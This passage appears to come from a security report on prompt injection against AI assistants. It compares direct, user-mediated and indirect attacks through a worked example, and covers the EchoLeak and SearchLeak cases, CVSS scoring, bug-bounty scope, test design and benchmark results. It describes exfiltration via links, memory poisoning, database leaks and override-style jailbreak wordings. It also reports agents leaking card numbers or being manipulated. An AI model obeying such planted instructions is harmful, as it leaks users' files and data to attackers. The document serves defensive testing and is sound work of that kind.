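The direct attacker reads the assistant's reply on his own screen. The other two attackers have to get the data out, often by putting it in the address of an image or web page. Closing those channels would protect the contracts, but it would not stop a payload that changes a supplier's bank details or saves a false memory, because the attacker doesn't need to see a reply to do either.

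The invoice has more chances to work than the pasted prompt because it stays in the mailbox, while Ana would probably paste a disappointing prompt only once or twice. Suppose the invoice has a 5% chance of working each time the assistant reads it. If Ana's searches for supplier correspondence bring it up 20 times, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works at least once is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

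After a user-mediated attack, the logs would show Ana's account opening the contracts and sending them to a stranger, and the chat history would contain her message asking for exactly that. An investigator who looked no further might conclude that she was the thief. The invoice attack would leave better evidence in her favour, because the history would show a routine request, then the attachment, then an action she never asked for. In both cases the records don't name the attacker, and he can be traced only through the forum post or the email.

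A direct attacker can also save false memories, but they go into his own account and don't mislead anyone else unless the company shares memory between users.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. A user with no access to the folder told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

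Ana's assistant is in much the same position when she pastes the stranger's prompt. The file store checks whether the request comes from a session that may open the contracts, and Ana's session may. The attacker lacks that permission, but the store doesn't check him.

Ana's case is harder to fix than Hardy's. The user who gave Hardy's compiler its instructions lacked permission, so the system could have checked that user's rights instead of the compiler's. The same check would not help here, because Ana submitted the prompt herself and is entitled to read the contracts and send them to people. In a sense Ana is a confused deputy too, because she is unknowingly using her authority for someone else.

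Web browsers have long had a similar weakness, called cross-site request forgery. A hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where she is logged in, and the site accepts it because the browser sends her login with it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a version in which the forged request writes a false entry directly into an assistant's memory, and the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation. The model reads no hostile prompt at the time of the attack, so a prompt filter would have nothing to detect. They developed this scenario by analogy with documented attacks and do not report that anyone has used it.

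The term doesn't fit the temporary worker. However badly the model behaves for him, he is using his own permissions on his own behalf.

### When an outsider's own chat is enough

Direct attacks become much more dangerous when the assistant has permissions of its own. Suppose Ana's company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their orders. The simplest way to build it is to give the bot one database account that can read every order, and rely on the model to show each customer only their own. An outsider can then open the chat and try to make the bot reveal any customer's orders. He doesn't need an account or another user to deceive, and he can read the bot's replies and keep trying.

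Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration of this by Pedro and colleagues. A website visitor typed a request in ordinary language, a model translated it into a database command, and the application ran the command. The visitor had no direct access to the database, but the chatbot's account could read every table and run any kind of command. Asking for the contents of the users table was enough to produce a command that fetched them. This required no jailbreak or technical knowledge, because the application already used the model to turn requests into commands.

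Prompt instructions restricting dangerous operations, such as deleting or changing records, did not reliably stop attackers. Pedro and colleagues also showed that an attacker could affect other users by adding a database record containing a payload. When someone later asked about job openings, the chatbot answered that there were none. This attack is indirect because the chatbot fetches the record while answering someone other than the attacker.

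This was research, and no company lost data in it, but it shows that the weakness lies mainly in the account the developer gave the bot. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian make the same point about a family of attacks in which the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach an older kind of flaw instead of creating a new one. In their test application, TicketOracle, the assistant could fetch web addresses, and they tried to make it send requests of the attacker's choosing from the company's server. Such a server can often reach internal systems that an outsider can't, so its place on the network works like a permission. Susceptibility varied substantially across five scenarios and seven models. Choosing a more resistant model would therefore reduce the risk, but the next update could raise it again.

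An outsider can also reach staff through the bot's output. If the bot writes web page code and the application saves it in a support ticket, the code may run in the browser of the employee who opens the ticket, using that employee's login. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a real flaw of this type in DeepSeek's chat page, where code in the model's reply could read login data stored in the browser. That reply appeared in the same session as the prompt, so an attacker would have had to get the victim to submit the prompt. This isn't necessary when the application saves the reply for someone else to open.

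Limiting the model to the user's own permissions works well for the public bot, although it fails for Ana's paste. If the bot looks up orders with the customer's permissions, an outsider who fully controls the model still sees only his own orders.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the value of a click

EchoLeak was an indirect attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant that SearchLeak later targeted. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. According to PT Security's *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, the attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot about a routine task. Copilot then retrieved the email as background, followed the instructions to collect internal data, and put the data into a link that delivered it to the attacker's server. The data could come from OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams, Microsoft's file storage and chat services.

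The researchers who found the flaw called this kind an "LLM Scope Violation", in which a model leaks privileged data without the user intending it. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected the same product and could be used to steal much the same data, so comparing their official scores helps show how much a click counts. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Each score comes with a vector, a short code listing the judgements behind it. Microsoft and NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, each scored both flaws. GCVE (2025), a public database, gives both vectors for EchoLeak. For SearchLeak, Microsoft's vector is in its advisory, and NIST's is in the change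 log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026).

| Flaw and scorer | User interaction | Scope | Harm to confidentiality | Harm to integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | None | Changed | High | Low | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, NIST | None | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Required | Unchanged | High | None | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak, NIST | None | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |

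Scope is "changed" if the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw, and harm to integrity means the attacker can alter data. The four vectors are otherwise the same. In each, the attack works over a network, is not complex, does not require the attacker to have an account and does not stop the service working.

In version 3.1 of the system, which all four scores use, user interaction (UI) enters as one factor in a score for how easy the attack is:

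$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The first three factors, for the network, the complexity and the attacker's account, are 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85 for all four vectors. UI is 0.85 if the attack needs no user action and 0.62 if it does, so $E$ is about 3.9 without a click and 2.8 with one. When scope is unchanged, the final score is $E$ plus a harm score, rounded up to one decimal place. High harm to confidentiality alone adds 3.6, which gives 7.5 without a click and 6.5 with one.

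The click therefore lowers SearchLeak's score by one point. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, and the other 1.8 points of the difference come from its judgement that EchoLeak changed scope and let the attacker alter some data. It is unclear why scope should differ, since in both attacks a flaw in Copilot exposed mail and files kept in other services. Most of the difference is unrelated to the click, so comparing only the total scores could exaggerate how much a click reduces an attack's severity.

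NIST gave the two flaws identical vectors, so its scoring doesn't reflect the click that one of them requires. It recorded its analysis on 8 June 2026, a week before The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) described how the attack worked. The public description available at the time was a single sentence that doesn't mention a link. But Microsoft's vector was already in the record, and NIST gave no reason in its entry for departing from it.

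Microsoft also rated SearchLeak "Critical" on a separate scale, although its CVSS score of 6.5 is in the medium band. Under Microsoft's severity rules for AI systems, a prompt injection is Critical if it can steal another user's data without any user interaction. SearchLeak needed a click, so that wording did not require a Critical rating. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative document about software in general, allows a reduction from Critical to Important for some server flaws that need a user's help. Microsoft evidently did not think SearchLeak's click justified a reduction.

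The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a third method, which helps organisations decide how urgently to act. It classed EchoLeak as automatable with total technical impact. It classed SearchLeak as not automatable with partial technical impact, according to *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a site that tracks exploits. SearchLeak probably counts as not automatable because the victim has to click a link, although an attacker could easily automate sending that link to 10,000 people.

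### What "user interaction required" leaves out

The factor of 0.62 is a fixed discount, so it is the same for a link that half the staff would open and a long prompt that one person in 1,000 would paste. It also does not account for how many people the attacker can reach, which matters at least as much for the expected number of victims.

The score also doesn't depend on what the user has to believe. In SearchLeak, the user only had to think a link to Microsoft's site was worth opening, while Ana had to trust a stranger's prompt, copy it and submit it. If both attacks exposed the same data, both would score 6.5.

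The score also leaves out the victim's own access. PT Security's *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) notes that SearchLeak inherited access to everything the victim could open in the organisation. The score is therefore the same whether a new receptionist or the finance director clicks, though the losses could be very different.

Version 3.1 also uses 0.62 for an attack that needs an ordinary account but no help from a user. If the temporary worker's direct attack disclosed as much as SearchLeak, it would score 6.5 as well. The two attacks would need almost entirely different defences, so an assessor who sorts findings by score alone will miss which route each attack took.

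EchoLeak needed no click, but it did need an employee who used Copilot, so even "none" is less clear than it looks. CVSS version 4 has a finer scale. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines "passive" as limited, involuntary interaction, and "active" as the user deliberately doing something specific with the system and the attacker's payload. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction. The new definition also counts a process that a user starts. On that reading, EchoLeak could be passive, because the employee's routine question set it off.

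Ana's paste would count as active. SearchLeak is debatable, because the victim clicks deliberately but doesn't know she is submitting a prompt. The newer scale would separate most pasted prompts from attacks that happen during normal work, but it would still class a prompt Ana could have read with a paragraph that a web page secretly altered as she copied it.

### A flaw in the product, or a deceived user?

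Software companies run bug-bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and the rules must define which reports count. If an attack works only because a user believed a lie, the company may call it social engineering (deceiving people, as in phishing) and not count it as a flaw.

That view is most convincing when the user could have read the whole prompt. If a caller persuades Ana to email him the contracts, nobody blames the email program, and pasting a prompt that asks for the same thing in plain words is not very different. Anthropic similarly argued after its internal phishing exercise that a human contractor would have followed the script. The problem also has no obvious fix, since people often want the assistant to follow what they paste.

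Under the March 2025 version of Google's general bounty rules, bugs "requiring exceedingly unlikely user interaction" may not qualify for a reward. The example given is a bug that requires the victim to type attack code into Google Maps by hand and then double-click an error message. A company that rewarded such reports would be paying for the attacker's ability to persuade users, which it can't fix with a patch.

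AI products make the line harder to draw. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) contrasts a login page, which either checks passwords correctly or doesn't, with an AI feature, which may be specified to do little more than respond helpfully. A strange response might be a flaw or something the model has always done, and it may not recur on a second attempt. The article also cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, showing a 540% rise in prompt injection findings. A vendor that accepted every report with a persuasive pretext could soon have more reports than it could check.

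The case for calling these attacks product flaws is strongest for links. The victim of SearchLeak agreed to open a page on Microsoft's genuine site, and the product treated that as a request to search her mailbox. Cross-site request forgery is a precedent from web security. It often starts with a victim opening the wrong page, but security teams regard it as a flaw in the site that receives the forged request, because that site should not treat a request from her browser as proof of what she wants.

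Judging by their responses, the vendors have largely accepted this for links, where they cannot prevent the click but can change what it does. Microsoft gave SearchLeak an official number and its highest severity rating. OpenAI added protections after Tenable reported ChatGPT's prefilled links, and Anthropic stopped its desktop app from sending a link's prompt automatically.

Google's reward criteria for bugs in AI products depend partly on what the user can see. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible. The criteria, which also appear in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, accepted prompt injections that are "invisible to victims" and change the victim's account or assets. Text hidden in a prefilled link would qualify if it changed something in the account, but a readable prompt that Ana pasted without reading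 probably would not.

About two years later, Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws and admitted that the scope had not always been clear, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes one category as covering lasting manipulation of an AI environment "without significant user interaction". A single click on an ordinary-looking link should not count as significant interaction, and copying a long prompt from a forum should, but a researcher could reasonably argue about a "Summarize with AI" button that also needs a press of Enter.

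Visibility seems the fairest test, but it works badly in some cases. The unreadable prompts that Fu and colleagues produced were fully visible, yet no user could have understood them. Mistral stopped its chatbot from displaying outside images, which closed the leak however the payload arrived, so it did not have to decide whose fault the paste was. Many of these attacks also combine a deception with a technical weakness that would exist without it. In SearchLeak, for example, Bing fetched any image address it was given. If a researcher reports the weakness separately, the vendor has much less to dispute.

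That approach stops working when the payload uses only normal features. If Ana pastes a readable prompt and the assistant emails the contracts to a stranger, the email tool has worked as designed. The vendor is right that it can't patch her trust in the forum post, but it also designed the product to let the assistant send files to a new address without asking her first.

If the vendor replies that such a report is out of scope, it will not pay for the report. Ana's company would still lose the contracts, so it has to include the attack in its own assessment.

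## Testing a system against both routes

Ana's company can test its assistant by attacking it before real attackers do. But the result will be hard to use if the testers report only that "4% of attacks succeeded". Readers also need to know what the attackers wanted, whose account they used and what the testers counted as one attack.

### The test plan

Testers should settle the plan before they see any results, or they may be tempted to pick the goal or denominator that makes the results look best.

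1. State the attacker's goal as an event that someone can check. "The assistant misbehaves" leaves a lot to argue about, and "the text of a dummy contract reaches an outsider" leaves very little.
2. Fix the route and the account. For a direct attack, the tester types into an account with the attacker's permissions. For user-mediated injection, he enters the payload in a copy of the victim's account, with her tools and permissions but with dummy files.
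3. Choose the number of tries and define a try. It could be one message, one conversation or one reading of a web page. The plan should also state whether the attacker sees the replies and can adapt to them.
4. Run a harmless twin of each task, which needs the same steps but contains no attack. If the assistant can't email a contract when Ana openly asks it to, its failure to email one to an attacker is no evidence of security.
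5. Count each route separately and put the number of runs beside every percentage. Testers should also note whether the assistant's final reply showed any sign of the attack, since many users read nothing else.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes. They report that 17 models (94.4%) fell to a direct attack, 15 (83.3%) to a poisoned document and all 18 (100%) to a request from another AI agent. These percentages are shares of models, which are easily confused with the share of attempts that succeeded. The design is worth copying because the malware stayed the same while the route changed.

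How a test defines an attempt can even change which model looks safest. Cisco tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% for single prompts to 30.9% for conversations. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97, which gives each conversation figure a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

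### Why the human and the model need separate figures

A direct attacker can keep trying after a refusal, so a direct test should report how often the attacker succeeds within *k* tries. Testers have to measure this because they can't reliably calculate it from the single-try success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and repeated tries on those rarely helped.

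An attack's success also depends on the product around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The victim of a user-mediated attack will usually paste the prompt once, if at all. The test therefore needs to report separately the share of people who paste the prompt and the share of those runs in which the model obeys. If an attack harms 1% of the people who receive it, it could be that 10% of recipients paste the prompt and the model obeys in a tenth of those runs, or that 1% paste it and the model always obeys. A company would respond very differently to these two results, but couldn't tell them apart from the combined figure.

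The number of tries still matters for the model's figure, because a real attacker can practise on his own account. Testers should therefore try many versions, choose the best and run it again in fresh sessions. The fresh runs are necessary because luck probably raised the best version's score a little during the search.

### WebTrap Farm

Wu and colleagues built WebTrap Farm, a test set for AI agents that operate websites. It has 505 attack tasks, each paired with a harmless version. The researchers ran the tasks on six open-source harnesses, the programs that turn a model's output into clicks and typing. They tested each harness with seven models, for a total of 42 combinations and 21,210 attack runs. They also tested two commercial agents.

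In 160 of the tasks, a malicious user asks the agent for something harmful. These tasks cover five goals, such as cybercrime and misinformation, with eight basic requests for each. Wu and colleagues worded each request four ways: as a plain request, an order to ignore the rules, a role-play and a false claim of authority.

In the other 345 tasks, the attack is on a web page. In 158 of them, the page contains a prompt injection, which may be in visible text, hidden text or a link's address. The remaining 187 use deceptive design, such as a pop-up that imitates an official notice or a pre-ticked box. In both groups, the attacker wants the agent to give away sensitive information, download a malicious file or grant a permission such as camera access.

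The twin of a malicious request keeps the task but removes the harm. For example, if the attack has the agent post a biased statement on a forum, the twin has it post a positive one there. For a page that tries to trick the agent into downloading a file, the twin asks for the download directly. If the agent fails at both the attack and the twin, Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to lack of ability and exclude the run from the success rate.

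With those runs removed, attacks on the open-source agents succeeded 32.55% of the time:

| Agent | All attacks | Malicious user | Prompt injection on a page | Deceptive page design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 42.31% | 24.96% | 49.44% | 54.37% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 41.99% | 43.49% | 39.79% | 42.83% |
| Browser Use, reading screenshots | 34.08% | 21.17% | 40.55% | 36.17% |
| Browser Use, reading text | 33.84% | 25.87% | 35.38% | 37.13% |
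| Skyvern 1.0 | 21.80% | 32.75% | 8.04% | 24.02% |
| Agent-E | 20.24% | 8.48% | 25.16% | 23.01% |
| All six open-source harnesses | 32.55% | 27.34% | 33.54% | 35.27% |
| Claude Computer Use (commercial) | 16.85% | 9.59% | 16.67% | 22.12% |
| Gemini Computer Use (commercial) | 15.14% | 1.45% | 14.29% | 25.51% |

Excluding runs where the agent wasn't able to do the task makes a large difference for weaker agents. Agent-E showed that it could do the task in only 61.33% of cases, so attackers succeeded in about 12% of all its runs, compared with 20% of the runs that remained. The 20% is the fairer measure of how well it resists attacks, but the 12% is better for estimating how many users would be harmed, because an attack that fails only because the agent lacks ability still leaves the user unharmed.

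The route tested can change which model appears safer. Malicious users succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 3.25% of the time, while injections on pages succeeded 36.03% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model, the figures were 57.94% and 27.78%. A company that tested only one route would choose the model more vulnerable to the other.

The web figures need careful reading because they include "naive" tasks, in which the page contains no hostile instruction or persuasion. For example, a course-selection form might have a field for a credit card number. With SeeAct, the naive tasks in the injection group succeeded 50.00% of the time and the others 49.37%. In the naive tasks, the agent seems to have filled in whatever the form contained, which suggests that injected text accounts for little of the group's success rate. A harmless twin wouldn't reveal this, because it only checks that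 the agent can do the task. Testers also need a run with the original request and no payload, to see whether the harm happens anyway.

In all 160 user-side tasks the user is the attacker, so none tests an innocent user who passes on an attacker's text. The goals in these tasks would not suit the user-mediated route very well either, since they mostly involve harming other people, while someone who plants a prompt for Ana wants to harm Ana or her employer. A tester could fill the gap by taking the goals of the web tasks and putting them in the user's message, beneath a request that looks useful. The results for malicious users would be a poor guide to the results of this test, because a model may refuse to write abuse whoever asks, but it has no such reason to refuse when Ana asks it to send a file.

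### Where the agents stopped the attacks

Wu and colleagues also used the agents' logs to find the stage at which each defence took effect. The stages, in order, are interpreting the request, reading the page, planning and acting. The figures below are shares of the attacks not stopped at an earlier stage. The web columns combine injection and deceptive design.

| Agent | User attack: interpreting | User attack: planning | User attack: acting | Web attack: reading | Web attack: planning | Web attack: acting |
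|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 0% | 67.86% | 26.94% | 10.23% | 35.02% | 1.63% |
| Browser Use, text | 0% | 64.60% | 0% | 18.93% | 44.32% | 0% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 0% | 70.31% | 0% | 9.96% | 47.22% | 0% |
| Agent-E | 82.71% | 69.50% | 0% | 78.99% | 10.65% | 0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 42.79% | 35.54% | 0% | 15.38% | 78.17% | 0% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8.13% | 45.74% | 23.51% | 11.83% | 51.44% | 4.07% |

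Most agents stopped the largest share of attacks while planning. Agent-E stopped most of them sooner, partly because it passes on only the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task. Hardly any web attack failed at the last stage. By then the attack had become a series of clicks and form entries that each look ordinary.

These figures do not exactly match the overall attack success rates. The text version of Browser Use stopped user attacks only during planning, at a rate of 64.60%. That would leave 35.4% of attacks successful, but the measured success rate was 25.87%. The stage figures are therefore better for seeing where a defence works than for calculating how many attacks get past it.

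The researchers then changed parts of the agents and reran 100 sampled tasks. Skyvern 1.0 has an instruction to keep its plan tied to the user's goal. When they removed it, the share of web attacks stopped at the planning stage fell from 70.73% to 54.05%. Agent-E's planner normally works from a summary. When it could also see the user's original request, the share stopped at that stage rose from 19.35% to 43.59%. These results suggest that keeping the planner tied to the user's request helps against indirect injection. It would probably do little against the text Ana pasted, because the payload is part of her original request.

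A single visit can effectively give an attacker several tries, so testers should look at what happens within each run. In one run, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that ended with a request for a credit card number. It refused to enter the number at first. It then did not detect that the form had gone through and kept filling it in again, until it decided that the number was necessary and entered it.

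WebTrap Farm uses fixed attacks and runs each one once, so its figures are closer to the chance that a single try succeeds than to a determined attacker's chance of success. Repeating the whole test three times with two of the models changed the results little, with an average standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. Chance variation therefore seems small, but a stronger attacker could still succeed much more often.

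Many of the deceptive pages come from an earlier test, which Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Bots Take the Bait*. In that test, attacks on five agent frameworks running on GPT-4o succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. The paper calls this "social engineering", but the target is the agent, so an assessor can't use the figure to estimate what share of people would fall for a trick.

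### The 2025 red-teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports a much larger set of results, from human attackers who could adapt. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 got an agent to break its rules.

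That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's main success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. For breaches of confidentiality, the figures were 7.8% and 29.8%.

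Lupinacci and colleagues, by contrast, found that direct attacks succeeded against more models than poisoned documents did. The two results are compatible because the competition measured the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded, while Lupinacci and colleagues measured the share of models that fell at all. By that looser standard, every model in the competition failed, because participants got each one to show every kind of forbidden behaviour at least once.

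The two routes also had partly different tasks, and one of the four categories has no indirect figure, so the results are not enough to conclude that indirect attacks are five times as effective. Participants saw at once whether an attack had worked on either route, whereas someone who emails a payload to a stranger often finds out much later or never.

One of the direct tasks resembles the public chatbot that can read every customer's orders. The agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and instructions to show each user only their own. The participant had to obtain another patient's records and, as the only user, had to deceive only the model. Like WebTrap Farm, the competition separates hostile users from hostile data and has no category for an innocent user who enters a hostile prompt.

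Many of the successful attacks imitated a new system prompt, or imitated reasoning in which the model had already approved the request. Ana might well hesitate to paste such text. A tester who borrows payloads from a competition should therefore check that a person would plausibly enter them.

Zou and colleagues picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single query, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries they came close to 100% on most models. This shows that payloads carry over from one model to another, especially those that beat the more robust models, so an attacker may be able to rehearse without access to the assistant that his victims use. It does not mean that a beginner needs only ten tries, because these attacks had already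 worked on at least one model.

### What the newest system cards measure

Models have improved a great deal since 2025. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports results for direct and indirect injection separately, using attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August update to the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, which gives comparable figures for that model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.

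| Model | Route and test | Unit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, GPT-Red | Per attack | About 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct, GPT-Red | Share of attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, GPT-Red | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, Gray Swan | One attempt | 0.2% |
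| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, browser, safeguards on | 129 scenarios | 0 |

The Gray Swan test drew on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.05%, 3.77% and 20.0%. All three figures can be correct because the route, the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

Astra's direct figure is based on 99.99% resistance in tests where a "direct" attack means that the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or the developer. Ana's pasted prompt doesn't have to override anything, because it can ask for something she is entitled to request. An assistant could therefore score 100% on this test and still send her contracts to a stranger.

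Although no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try. Without the added safeguards, the attack success rate in the browser test was 3.70%, so an assessor should check which set-up the company uses.

In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered. This is a sensible measure of the model, but it leaves out how often the extension would encounter such attacks in ordinary use, which the company would have to estimate separately.

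Results also depend on the attacker's skill. In one indirect test, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI. The company also had GPT-Red attack a vending machine that an AI agent runs in its office. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut one item's price to $0.50, had an expensive new item listed for the same amount and cancelled another customer's order.

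Models still differ widely in how well they resist indirect attacks. Gray Swan's public tracker measures the share of these attacks that succeed within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a share of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that changes its assistant's model can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

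### Measuring the human step

None of the attacks described so far came with a measured rate for the human step, and the 2% and 10% in the earlier calculations were only illustrations.

Phishing simulations measure something similar. A company sends its staff a fake phishing email and records who clicks, and sometimes who then enters a password. The click rate is a reasonable estimate for a prefilled link, because both attacks need the person to click a link. The company would still need to allow for people who click but aren't logged in or don't press Enter.

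The click rate is a poor estimate of how often people will paste a prompt. Pasting takes more steps, which should make it rarer, but people have learned to be suspicious of links, and many are used to copying prompts from strangers. The click rate also depends heavily on the message, so a company's rate for one email may not predict its rate for another.

Fake-fix pages, often called ClickFix, are closer to a pasted prompt. Such a page shows a false error or security check and has the visitor paste a command into her own computer to get past it. The physical steps are almost the same. But the visitor may be more willing than someone pasting a prompt, because she wants to get rid of an obstacle, or less willing, because she has to open a system window that she may never have used. Reports of infected computers can't show how often visitors comply without the number who saw the page and left.

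The company will therefore have to run its own test. It could send staff a useful prompt containing an unusual but harmless instruction and a unique code. The testers should search the assistant's input logs for the code to see who submitted the prompt. If they counted only the cases where the assistant followed the instruction, they would miss staff who submitted the prompt but whose assistant ignored the instruction, and would again be measuring the person and the model together. They should also count people who reported the message, since one early report could stop a real attack before most staff had seen it.

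### A worked report for Ana's company

The numbers in this example are invented. The company has 400 employees and wants to know whether an outsider or a temporary worker could use its assistant to get the text of a supplier contract. The testers set up a copy of the system with dummy contracts.

For the direct route, the testers ran 40 attempts from a temporary worker's account, with up to 50 messages in each. For the user-mediated route, they tried 100 versions of a payload on an account of their own, chose the best and pasted it into 50 fresh copies of Ana's account. All 400 employees received a harmless version of the same prompt. The testers also put the payload in an invoice and had the assistant summarise the invoice 50 times.

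| Test | Runs or people | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: contract obtained within 50 messages | 40 attempts | 3 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
| User-mediated: person submits the prompt | 400 people | 12 | 3% | 2% to 5% |
| User-mediated: assistant sends the contract | 50 runs | 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| Indirect: assistant sends the contract | 50 runs | 2 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
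| Harmless twin: Ana openly asks for the contract to be sent | 50 runs | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Same pasted prompt without the payload | 50 runs | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

All three direct successes involved the same file, a contract saved in a folder open to all staff. Moving it to a restricted folder would have prevented all three. In nine other attempts the model tried to open Ana's folder, but the file store denied access. The model was therefore fairly easy to persuade, and the file permissions blocked most of the attacks that got past it.

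The harmless version failed in two of the 50 runs, and the pasted attack failed in the same two. In the other 48 runs, the assistant sent the contract 20 times, or 42%. The testers would use this rate to compare the assistant with another product. To estimate harm, they would use 20 of 50, or 40%, because the contract didn't leak in the two runs where the assistant couldn't send it.

The prompt was about supplier records, so it appealed mainly to people who work with them. Nine of the 12 people who submitted it could open supplier contracts, so the expected number of victims is 40% of nine, or 3.6. Only a quarter of all staff can open the contracts, so multiplying the averages for a message to all 400 people would give 400 × 3% × 40% × 25% = 1.2 victims, understating the expected harm by a factor of three.

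The interval of 28% to 54% reflects only random variation across 50 runs with one payload and doesn't account for other payloads an attacker might find. If the company later changes the model and the old payload stops working, the testers will have to try new versions of the payload before they can report that the risk has fallen.

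## Defences in the model and its filters

In the invented test at Ana's company, the assistant sent out the contract in 40% of the runs with the pasted payload. Buying a better model or putting a filter in front of it can work very well against someone typing his own attacks. But most of these defences depend on what a message asks for or who sent it, and when Ana pastes a stranger's prompt, the request may be ordinary and she is the sender.

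### Refusal training

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. A direct attacker who wants a recipe for a nerve agent has to get past this training first. The training works just as well if Ana unknowingly pastes the same request, because the model should refuse it whoever asks. It may even work a little better, since the attacker would have to put a jailbreak in the payload, and Ana might wonder why a prompt for tidying up supplier records contains a long role-play.

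However, an attacker who goes through Ana seldom needs the model to do anything it would refuse. OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 edition, a model should by default obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a limited, safe answer. The memory prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons don't obviously belong in any of those categories. Ana might well write "remember this site as trusted" about her own employer's website. As a payload, the same instruction is harmful only because the site's owner wrote it and she doesn't know it is there, and the wording reveals neither fact.

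A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish a planted request from an identical honest one. Planted prompts often differ a little, for instance by praising the site at length, so a filter could catch some of them. But honest requests are presumably far more common. Suppose one memory request in 1,000 is planted, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 planted ones and interrupt 999 honest ones, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

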